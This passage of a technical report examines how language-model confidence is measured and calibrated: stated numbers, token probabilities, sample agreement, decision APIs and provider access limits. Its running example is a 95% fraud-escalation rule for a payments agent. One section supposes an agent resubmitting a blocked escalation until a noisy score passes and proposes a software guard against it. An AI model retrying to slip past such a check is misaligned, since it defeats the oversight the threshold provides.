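Overconfidence is greatest when a model chooses its own cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its stated chances averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of them. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because picking the cases with the highest estimates also picks many of the worst overestimates. An agent that searches thousands of payments and reports the most suspicious ones selects its cases in the same way.

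### A threshold on top of a round number

Even the strongest models use few of the 101 values on a 0–100 scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on exam questions, school math and misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Right at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
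| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |

The accuracy figures may be too low. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 got 78% of the school math problems right, but Xiong and colleagues had measured 93.6% for the much older GPT-4 on problems from the same set. If the grading was too strict, the models were less overconfident than they appear in the table, but the bunching would be the same because it doesn't depend on the grading.

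Bunching makes a 95% rule very sensitive to small differences in wording. GPT-5.2 states a confidence of exactly 95% for 42% of its answers, so changing the rule from "at least 95%" to "more than 95%" switches all of those answers from passing to failing.

The following invented distribution shows the problems this could cause. An agent stated a probability of fraud for each of 200 suspicious payments, and investigators later checked them all.

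| Stated probability | Payments | Frauds | Share that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| 95 | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| 92 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 90 | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 85 | 30 | 18 | 60% |

Raising the cutoff from 95 to 96 reduces the number of payments the company escalates from 110 to 30, so one point changes the decision on 80 payments, or 40% of the total. Lowering the cutoff from 95 to 93 changes nothing, because no payment has a value in between.

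If a missed fraud costs 1 unit and a false escalation costs 19, the cutoff of 95 costs 308 units (13 false escalations and 61 missed frauds). The cutoff of 96 costs 148 (one false escalation and 129 missed frauds), and never escalating costs 158. Raising the cutoff from 95 to 96 therefore takes the rule from nearly twice as costly as never escalating to slightly less costly, though a manager choosing between the two cutoffs would probably see no difference.

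Recalibrating a stated 95 to 85% would keep those 80 payments below the threshold but could not separate the likely frauds from the doubtful ones. Some may be near-certain frauds and others little better than guesses, if the model states 95 by default or whenever it has committed to a verdict.

Changing the scale helps only a little. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 lowered the calibration error of all six models, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2. But only 19 and 20 reach 95% on that scale, which leaves even fewer usable values for the rule. Unusual scales didn't stop the bunching. GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 77% of the time on a scale from 0 to 73.

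A company that uses stated confidence should therefore check how the stated numbers are distributed across its own payments before choosing a cutoff, unless it trains the model to give better numbers. A cutoff in a gap between common values, such as 96 or 97 in the invented example, is less sensitive to small changes than one on a common value. The company then has to keep the format fixed, because a new template could move the whole cluster from 95 to 90 or 98.

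## Combining signals, or training a model to give the number

Token probabilities shift with the prompt, repeated samples can agree on a mistake, and stated numbers bunch at a few round values. A company might therefore decide not to base its 95% rule on any single raw signal. It could instead combine several signals into one score, or use a model trained to give a more accurate confidence number.

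### Averaging over the digits

When the agent writes "95", it picks each digit from a probability distribution, and the text shows only the digit it picked. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use the whole distribution and replace each digit with its average:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d),

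where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the agent writes "95" for two payments, with these digit probabilities:

| Payment | Tens digit | Units digit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (0.80), 8 (0.15), 7 (0.05) | 5 (0.70), 8 (0.20), 0 (0.10) | 87.5 + 5.1 = 92.6 |
| B | 9 (0.99), 8 (0.01) | 5 (0.60), 8 (0.30), 7 (0.10) | 89.9 + 6.1 = 96.0 |

The written numbers are the same, but only payment B now passes a cutoff of 95. The score is roughly the average of the numbers the model would write if it rated the same verdict many times. It is approximate because the interface returns units-digit probabilities only for the tens digit the model wrote, and those probabilities might differ after another tens digit. The formula also needs token probabilities and a separate token for each digit, and it doesn't cover a reply of "100".

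Averaging tends to lower high numbers, since there is more room below 95 than above it, so the company has to choose its cutoff again. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They read only the first digit after "0." and compute Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05). The highest possible score is 0.95, and only when the digit 9 has a probability of 1, so a rule requiring at least 95% would almost never allow an escalation.

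Merdjanovska and colleagues compared their hybrid with five existing methods, using the open model Qwen3-32B on four text-classification tasks. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of predictions rejected (AUARC), where higher is better. Compute figures are relative to predicting the label alone.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
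| One stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses, each with a stated number | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |
| Agreement of four runs | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Average stated number over four runs | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Stated number averaged over digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |

The hybrid gained 2.3 points of AUARC over one stated number without extra compute. It barely changed the calibration error (ECE), and asking for two guesses did better on both AUROC and ECE. The hybrid's main benefit is that it offers many more cutoffs to choose from.

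On one of the tasks, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, Qwen3-32B wrote only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95 for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of predictions left an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching at least 98% meant using the next available cutoff, which rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. The digit average had 630 different values and reached 98% by rejecting 28.1%. This example slightly overstates the digit average's advantage, because the 23.6% cutoff missed the target by a single error among about 660 accepted predictions.

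Gaps between usable cutoffs also distort published comparisons. Many papers draw a straight line between neighboring cutoffs on the accuracy curve, although a company can't choose a point between them. Agreement of four runs ranked first among the five existing methods when scored this way, with an AUARC of 0.808, but last when Merdjanovska and colleagues counted only the cutoffs that exist.

### Joining agreement with another signal

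Other combinations bring in repeated samples. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, tested a score called CoCoA, which multiplies two kinds of uncertainty:

uncertainty = −ln P(answer) × (average dissimilarity between the answer and the other samples).

If the answer has a probability of 0.5 and two of ten other samples are entirely different from it, the uncertainty is 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.14. If all ten samples match the answer, the uncertainty is 0, whatever the token probability. A mistake that the model repeats in every sample therefore gets full confidence. Hobelsberger and colleagues also describe a more cautious rule that takes the larger of the two uncertainties, so a high value for either one can block an answer.

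They ran the tests on a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B:

| Questions | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, CoCoA | ECE, token probability | ECE, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.646 | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.573 | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| Trivia | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| School math | 0.548 | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

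Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall, but it improved the ranking by at most 0.014 over token probability alone and made it clearly worse on math. The lower calibration errors are hard to reproduce in a live system, because the researchers converted both scores to a 0–1 scale using the range of values in the test set. With that method, the confidence score for a payment would depend on the other payments in the batch.

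They also combined agreement with stated confidence by adding up the stated numbers from the runs that gave the most common answer and dividing by the total from all runs. If four runs give "fraud" at 0.95 and one gives "not fraud" at 0.80, the score is 3.80/4.60 = 0.83, close to the plain agreement of 0.80. When the stated numbers are close together, the formula gives nearly the same result as counting votes. On school math, the combined score raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.736 with five separate runs. On yes/no questions, which are closest to a fraud verdict, the AUROC fell from 0.646 to 0.636.

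Combining two signals helps little when one is much better than the other. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, a number stated with the answer had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, while agreement with three extra samples had 0.765 and 0.790. Mixing the two in fixed proportions brought no statistically reliable improvement. All three extra samples matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

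### Training a model to use more of the scale

A developer can instead train the model to state better numbers. One common reward for an answer with stated confidence c is

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

In practice the model can learn only from numbers it tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers to math problems. They also proved that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model writes it, so a model that nearly always writes 0.95 learns very little about 0.60. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 91% of the problems in one math set and 52% in a harder one, but its average confidence was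 only about 10 points lower on the harder set.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before the rewards begin. The model attempts each problem 50 times. If q is the share of attempts that were right, each attempt gets the target

c* = 0.5q + 0.5z.

For a problem with q = 0.6, the model learns to state 0.80 after a right answer and 0.30 after a wrong one. These targets average 0.60, so they stay honest about the problem while still separating good attempts from bad. The researchers then draw equally many examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the correct ones. (A related method, CALIBER, trains confidence both before and after reasoning.)

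The table shows the effect of adding CalibSFT to the reward training, for three ways of reading the confidence. The other tasks include trivia, reading comprehension and logic, none of which were in the training data.

| Signal | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
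| First digit, averaged by token probability | 0.150 → 0.101 | 0.836 → 0.877 | 0.305 → 0.193 | 0.697 → 0.715 |
| Average stated number among agreeing runs | 0.176 → 0.097 | 0.854 → 0.876 | 0.305 → 0.182 | 0.708 → 0.725 |

All three improved, with no loss of accuracy. They aren't independent confirmations, though, because each is a different reading of the same trained number. The model also used far more of the scale. On the other tasks, its spread of values was equivalent to about 73 equally common numbers, up from 7. But a calibration error of 0.18 is still much too large for a 95% rule. Without the reward training, CalibSFT worsened the ranking on those tasks, lowering AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

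In a smaller study, a model's stated confidence got worse after training with almost no low-confidence examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* aimed to put the information from ten samples into a single stated number, with a protocol and stopping rule registered in advance. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the confidence target, from 5% to 95%. Counting right answers requires an answer key, unlike an ordinary agreement score. The protocol kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly every target was high. The stated number's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and the experiment ended under its stopping rule.

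An unregistered second attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. The model now rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%, each about half the time, and only 77% of the answers it rated 95% were right. A fraud rule with a 95% threshold would have accepted all of those answers. On MMLU's exam questions, which were not in the training data, the AUROC was 0.616.

### What a trained number tracks

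Both studies found weaker results on unfamiliar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated why in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics always differed from the training topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with that probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, although the researchers then read the prediction from an added output instead of from text.

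They compared the trained predictions with a second quantity, output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

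The predictions mostly tracked accuracy on arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, but they tracked consistency more closely on science and medicine. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted less than 25%, the chance level, even on the many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, predictions shifted further toward consistency as the questions became less like the training data.

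Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it can't tell them apart from its internal state. It can learn how often it is right on topics near its training data, but elsewhere it can only rely on how strongly it favors one answer. The study tested small models that answered without reasoning, so larger ones may do better. If the pattern holds for fraud, a model trained on exam questions to state its confidence would give a number that could stand in for the agreement score and take less computation. Like the agreement score, that number would miss mistakes the model makes repeatedly.

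### Jev, a model sold for its probabilities

Jev, the model whose rounded outputs Brom studied, is a commercial attempt to solve the problem by training. It returns a probability for each option on a list and generates no text. In the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026), the founder of Jev's maker, TypeSafe, says that the company trained it by "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and that all its answers come with calibrated probabilities. Husain and Saha (2026) note in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI soon released similar products.

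Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, points out that the launch announcement gives no calibration figures and uses larger models' predictions as its reference instead of known outcomes. In Islam's test, Jev sorted the messages into 77 categories with 79.5% accuracy, an average confidence of 88.1% and an ECE of 0.086. The 41% of answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

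Fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the typical calibration error on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels reduced it almost no further. But for 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0, which no temperature can raise. Islam estimates that 58% to 60% of messages could go through without human review if the cutoff were set on labelled messages to give 95% accuracy.

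### From support messages to fraud

These repairs depend on labelled cases that resemble the ones the rule will be applied to. Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no vendor can promise calibration for every customer. Two companies that send Jev the same input get the same probability, even if fraud is much more common at one of them.

Suppose a developer fits a model on labelled payments, half of them fraudulent, and exactly 95% of the payments that score 0.95 are frauds. The odds of fraud at that score are 19 to 1. At a company where only 1% of payments are fraudulent, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same there as in the training data, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 99, or a 16% probability of fraud instead of 95%.

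Putting the company's fraud rate in the prompt may not be enough. Islam cites a stress test in which someone asked Jev to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev chose the same face every time, gave it an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time.

*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) provides the closest evidence on rare events. The study used Jev to find details such as seizures and lost wheels in police crash reports. Jev's probabilities ranked the reports well but overstated how common the events were. Recalibrating on human labels cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Jev's two-decimal output limited this correction because its smallest value above zero is 0.01. For an event that occurs in one report out of a thousand, the closest values Jev can give are 0.00, which rules the event out, and 0.01, which is ten times too high.

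Some experience carries over between tasks. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates a model's confidence without changing its weights, using a record of its past tasks and the grade each one received. A record from another set of questions or another model usually worked too, though calibration was slightly worse. It failed where the models made different errors, and a company with no graded fraud cases couldn't tell whether this would happen with its own agent.

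The company could try to collect its own labels. Molas thinks a few hundred can be enough for a correction, and Islam needed only 50. But if 1% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 50 contains no fraud 61% of the time, and a sample of 400 contains about four frauds. Labelling mostly suspicious payments would turn up more frauds, and the company could then weight the results to match its full set of files, much as Rafe and Das did with their crash reports. However, their labellers only had to judge what each report said, while a fraud label depends on what the supplier did.

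## Which signals can be read from today's models

The company in the payments example probably rents its model through a provider's API, the interface its software uses to send requests and receive replies. Token probabilities and the original form of P(True) require data beyond the text of those replies, and the providers of the most capable models now mostly withhold that data.

### OpenAI: only with reasoning switched off

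OpenAI's current models can write hidden reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove any request for token probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they return no token probabilities. The *Changelog* entry for September 3, 2026 states this explicitly for Astra.

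Access to token probabilities has also changed between versions. EvoLink's *GPT All-Model API*, a reseller's reference, lists them for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 but not for GPT-5.5 or 5.6. A company that had based its threshold on GPT-5.4's probabilities would have lost the signal by upgrading.

These rules predate GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, includes an example that uses this model. The example doesn't request token probabilities, so the empty field for them doesn't show whether the model can return them. GPT-6.2 Astra probably follows the same rule as GPT-6 Astra, and a developer could check with one test request.

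Where OpenAI does return probabilities, they cover the tokens the model wrote and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The limit of 20 rarely matters for a yes/no verdict. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.90, "no" is missing from the list, and the least likely token listed has a probability of 0.0005. Then "no" has a probability of at most 0.0005, and the renormalized probability of "yes" is at least 0.90/0.9005, or about 0.999. If the interface returned only the probability of "yes", the probability of "no" could be anything up to 0.10, and the renormalized probability of "yes" could be anything from 0.90 to 1.

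Developers have run into that narrower limit. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one participant found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the most likely token, but requests for two or more top tokens caused a server error. Another participant later got the top 20 tokens from GPT-5.4 but still got the error from GPT-5.4 mini.

OpenAI's models return probabilities only for the text they generate, so the company can't submit a finished finding and get its probability, as Kim and Kang did with open models. It has to ask the model a yes-or-no question instead.

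### Google, Anthropic and open models

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned token probabilities. In August 2026, J_Kvt reported in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the newer models did not. The reply was that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It doesn't mention Gemini 4, so a company using that model should test whether it returns token probabilities.

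Anthropic's interface reportedly rejects requests for token probabilities with an error, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some gateways, which pass requests on to several providers, instead drop that part of the request and return an ordinary reply. Software that relies on token probabilities should therefore check that the reply includes them.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the main exception. DeepInfra, a company that hosts them, lets customers get the log probability of each generated token and of 1 to 20 alternatives (*Log Probabilities*). A company that runs an open model on its own computers can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary after any text.

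| Model | As of | Token probabilities | P(True) | Agreement and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Sept. 2026 | no | only as a written number | yes |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Oct. 2026 | with reasoning off | with reasoning off | yes |
| Gemini 3.X | Aug. 2026 | no | only as a written number | yes |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 2026 | reportedly no | only as a written number | yes |
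| Open model at DeepInfra | undated | yes, up to 20 per position | yes | yes |
| Open model on own computers | any time | yes, whole vocabulary | yes | yes |

Agreement has a restriction that the last column doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so the company can't choose how much its runs vary. A participant in the GPT-5.2 thread also reports that earlier GPT-5 models ran at a fixed "top_p" of 0.98, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 98% of the probability. At that setting, a one-word verdict with a probability of 0.98 or more would come out the same every time, so agreement couldn't distinguish 98% from 99.9%.

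### Probabilities as a separate product

OpenAI and Google now sell probabilities through separate interfaces, much like Jev's. OpenAI opened its Decisions API, which uses GPT-6 Luna, to all customers on October 22, 2026. The customer supplies the evidence, a question and the allowed answers (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). For a question type called a predicate, the API returns an estimated probability that a condition, such as "these records show fraud", is true. This estimate is the closest substitute for P(True) that OpenAI offers alongside its strongest models.

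Google followed on November 11 with Gemini Decision 1. Choi and Yu (2026) advertise its decisions as "calibrated" in *Gemini Decisions API*. Molas's objection that no vendor can promise calibration for every customer applies to this claim.

The probability also comes from a different model. If GPT-6 Astra investigates the supplier and the Decisions API scores the result, the company gets GPT-6 Luna's probability, based only on the evidence in the API request. A delivery note that Astra found affects the probability only if the software includes it in the request.

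It is unclear how finely graded these numbers are. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked OpenAI's API whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of exactly 0.0. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, relays a later report by Willison that Jev and OpenAI answer yes/no questions with 1.0 or 0.0, while Gemini gave values such as 0.92. That can hardly hold for every question, because Husain and Saha tuned cutoffs for six decision models that looked for errors in 100 logs of an apartment-leasing agent, and tuning would have changed nothing for a model with only two scores. OpenAI's scores best separated the faulty logs from the others. The APIs apply a cutoff of 0.50 by default, so a company with a 95% rule has to read the score itself.

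When a model gives graded scores, a strict cutoff can miss many true cases. In *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, Levin (2026) had Gemini Decision 1 judge whether 20 support tickets were about billing. Ten were, and eight of those scored above 0.50, but only three reached 0.95. Levin considers 20 tickets too few for choosing a threshold and recommends labelling at least 100 to 150 of each kind. At a fraud rate of 1%, finding 100 fraudulent payments would mean labelling about 10,000 randomly chosen ones.

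Switching between decision models can also change what a field means. In Levin's example, Gemini's "confidence" field repeats the probability, 0.853. Jev's "confidence" field is rescaled and would show 0.706 for the same probability.

### Why providers hold token probabilities back

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, so what follows is inference.

The most likely reason is that the token probabilities that would help the company set a threshold would also help a competitor copy the model. A competitor can train its own model on another model's replies, a practice called distillation, and probabilities provide more information for this training than words do. In the earlier four-token example, a list of probabilities shows that "yes" had 0.831 and "no" had 0.041, while a reply of "yes" shows only which token was produced. Without the list, the competitor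 would need about 1,350 replies to the same prompt to estimate the 0.831 to within two percentage points.

Probabilities for the whole vocabulary would reveal even more. A model typically computes its logits, often more than 100,000 of them, by multiplying a few thousand internal numbers by one fixed matrix. Someone who collects enough complete sets of logits can work out how many internal numbers the model uses and learn a good deal about the matrix.

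Providers may also withhold token probabilities to protect the hidden reasoning, since probabilities computed after it could leak some of its content. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud service, lets customers request a summary of the reasoning but warns that extracting the raw text by other means may break its usage policy. A participant in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guesses that OpenAI was already altering the probabilities it returned, to conceal special control tokens, and decided not to return any for reasoning models.

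The decision APIs fit the copying explanation, because they return probabilities only for the answers the customer lists. OpenAI's exception fits less well, because someone copying GPT-6 Sol can collect its token probabilities when reasoning is off. Perhaps OpenAI considers answers without reasoning less important to protect.

### The developer, the customer and the agent

A model's developer, such as OpenAI for GPT-6, can compute all four signals. It has every logit, the full reasoning trace (the working the model writes before it answers) and the pretrained version, and it can train the model to state better confidence numbers. A customer building software around the model can compute only the signals that the API's replies allow. The agent meant to follow the 95% rule has only the text in its context.

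An agent can't look up its own token probabilities, because the software that runs the model passes each chosen token back to it as input without the probability. It also can't count how many of 20 fresh runs would agree with it, because each run starts without any record of the others. If it writes "my token probability for fraud is 0.96", that is a stated confidence. If a 95% rule exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent applies it using its own judgement or, at best, a number it writes.

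The customer can change this by building the measurement into the surrounding software. For the payments agent, that could work as follows:

1. The agent calls an "escalate" tool, naming the payment and the evidence.
2. The software holds the call and places the evidence in a fixed prompt.
3. The software obtains a confidence signal, for example from a decision API or from 20 separate runs.
4. Ordinary code compares the signal with 0.95 and either releases the escalation or blocks it.

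Companies already use parts of this arrangement. Datadog, a monitoring company, uses the Decisions API to score the risk of commands that an agent generates, according to an engineer quoted in Newsroom America. Box, a document-storage company, uses the API to sort business documents and sends the lower-confidence cases to human reviewers.

The software also has to limit repeated attempts. If it reports to the agent that a payment scored too low, the agent may resubmit it, and repeated runs will not give exactly the same score. A payment with a true agreement rate of 0.90, which passes the 19-of-20 rule 39% of the time, has a 77% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. The simplest safeguard is to keep the first score unless the agent submits new evidence.

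### What each signal costs

Stated confidence and token probabilities can come with the original call, P(True) takes one extra call, and an agreement score over k runs takes k calls.

LiteLLM, a tool that routes requests to many providers, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a payment file is 10,000 tokens long and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and verdict, one call costs $0.20. The table also includes GPT-6 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens, and a decision API at $0.10.

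| Signal | Calls, including the verdict | Added delay | Total cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (GPT-6 Sol, reasoning off) | 1 | none | $0.02 |
| Stated confidence (Astra) | 1 | almost none | $0.20 |
| Astra's verdict, scored by a decision API | 2 | probably under a second | $0.201 |
| P(True) as a written number (Astra) | 2 | one more call | $0.40 |
| Agreement of 20 runs (Astra) | 20 | little, if the runs are simultaneous | $4.00 |
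| Agreement of 59 runs (Astra) | 59 | little, if the runs are simultaneous | $11.80 |

The delay for a decision API is based on Google's figures, which TrustList's *Gemini Decision 1* lists as 150 to 250 milliseconds for inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. One request can include up to 1,000 questions about the same input, so the company could ask about fraud, clerical error and split deliveries together.

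Agreement scores have become more awkward to collect from OpenAI's models. Older models accept a parameter, n, that returns several replies to one request, but newer ones reject it, according to OpenAI's reference page. The company using them therefore has to send the whole file again for each run. Caching recovers part of the cost, because Astra input costs $1 per million tokens instead of $10 if the model has recently processed it. The first run costs slightly more because the file has to be stored. With caching, 20 runs cost about $2.32 and 59 runs about $6.61.

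Even $11.80 is small compared with the harm of a false accusation. But 20 uncached runs on each of 100,000 payments would cost $400,000, so it makes sense to measure agreement only when the agent is about to escalate. These figures assume that one call is enough to judge a payment. An agent that searches many files would have to repeat its whole investigation for each run.

### Access that would change the choice

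If the company can use only GPT-6 Astra, it has to choose between agreement among repeated samples and a number the model writes, either a stated confidence or P(True). If the company is allowed to send the evidence to another service, it could also use a decision API, which costs a tenth of a cent per payment.

GPT-6.1 Terra could investigate with reasoning on, then answer a fixed yes/no question about the evidence in a separate request with reasoning off. The company would get a token probability from the same model that did the investigation, but the model would not have reasoned about the final question before answering it.

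A company has the least choice of signals when it uses a ready-made agent whose tool calls it can't intercept. Its software can still read the confidence number the agent writes, but perhaps only after the agent has acted.

Running an open model gives the company the most choice, including the option to score any wording of a finding. The company can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so an upgrade can't remove the token probabilities or change them so that the threshold no longer fits. But the model may be a weaker investigator, since the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

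## Whether the number tracks truth or readiness to commit

A company that can obtain all four signals still has to find out what they measure. A number between 0 and 1 is a probability of fraud only if it and the model's other numbers about the same payment together obey the laws of probability. It must also depend on the facts rather than on something else, such as the model's readiness to act.

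### Probabilities that have to fit together

Matta and colleagues test confidence signals against three rules of probability. Suppose exactly one explanation of the six invoices is right: a split order, separate deliveries or a clerk's error. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so 0.70, 0.30 and 0.20 can't all be correct.

The product rule gives the probability of a joint claim. If the delivery notes have a 0.8 probability of being forged, and a forgery has a 0.5 probability of being the supplier's work, then the probability that the supplier forged the notes is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. "The supplier forged the notes" can never be more likely than "the notes are forged", because it entails it.

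Numbers that obey these rules are called coherent. In the classic argument for coherence, someone who gives fraud 0.70 and no fraud 0.60 should be willing to pay $1.30 for two tickets, only one of which can pay out $1. A 95% rule could similarly let through two incompatible accusations that both score 0.97. Checking for coherence doesn't require knowing who was guilty, so the company could do it on its own files, where known outcomes are scarce.

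Matta and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, with 16 runs per question. They measured calibration, ranking and the sum rule on 1,500 hard factual questions, and the other two rules on questions that take two steps to answer. RMS calibration error is like ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

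| Signal | RMS calibration error | AUROC | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average product-rule error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 | 5.06 | 0.060 |
| P(True) | 0.700 | 0.596 | 4.13 | 0.268 |
| Agreement | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0 | 0.257 |

Agreement among repeated samples was by far the best signal for calibration and ranking. When asked the same question repeatedly, the model gave several incompatible answers and called nearly all of them almost certain. Its stated probabilities for the different answers to a question summed to about 6 on average, when they should sum to at most 1.

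Stated confidence did best on the product rule only because it was saturated. A signal stuck at 1.00 would satisfy the product rule, since 1.00 = 1.00 × 1.00, and would also pass the entailment test, since no claim would score higher than one it entails. Agreement also passes one test automatically, because the shares of the same 16 runs always add up to 1.

To test the entailment rule, Matta and colleagues compared each two-step question with an easier version that supplied the answer to the first step. For example, "Where was the director of this film born?" would be paired with the same question with the director's name filled in. When confidence was measured by agreement, the model was more confident on the harder version 31% of the time. With saturated scores, the rate was only 4.9%, because those scores are too close together to be out of order very often.

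The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose the model is 95% sure that a famous person directed the film, and it knows where that person was born. If the easier version of the question names someone obscure as the director, the model's confidence can coherently fall, because the new information has ruled out its original answer. Chance also produces some violations. If the true agreement rate is 0.80 for both versions, the harder one will still show higher agreement in 41% of comparisons based on 16 runs each. As Matta and colleagues acknowledge, violations could also mean that the spread of sampled answers doesn't reflect what the model believes. They found rates of 14% to 40% in five other models, but the reported standard errors imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model.

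### One model read in two ways

Some incoherence comes from the way the number is obtained. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. The two probabilities should sum to 1. Across 480 such pairs, based on short texts and medical abstracts, the sums for the open model Qwen3.8-27B differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 using the token probability of "yes" and 0.122 using stated numbers. For Jev, the model sold for its probabilities, the average difference was 0.064.

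With token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs. For one label, it gave average probabilities of 0.11 to "the label is X" and 0.42 to "the label is not X", which implies 0.58 for X. With stated numbers, it more often made the opposite mistake, answering "yes" to both in 47 pairs. A payment could therefore pass or fail a threshold depending on whether the company asks "is this fraud?" or "is this not fraud?" Confident answers were no safer with token probabilities. Even when Qwen's first answer was below 0.1 or above 0.9, the average miss was 0.272, while Jev's was 0.018.

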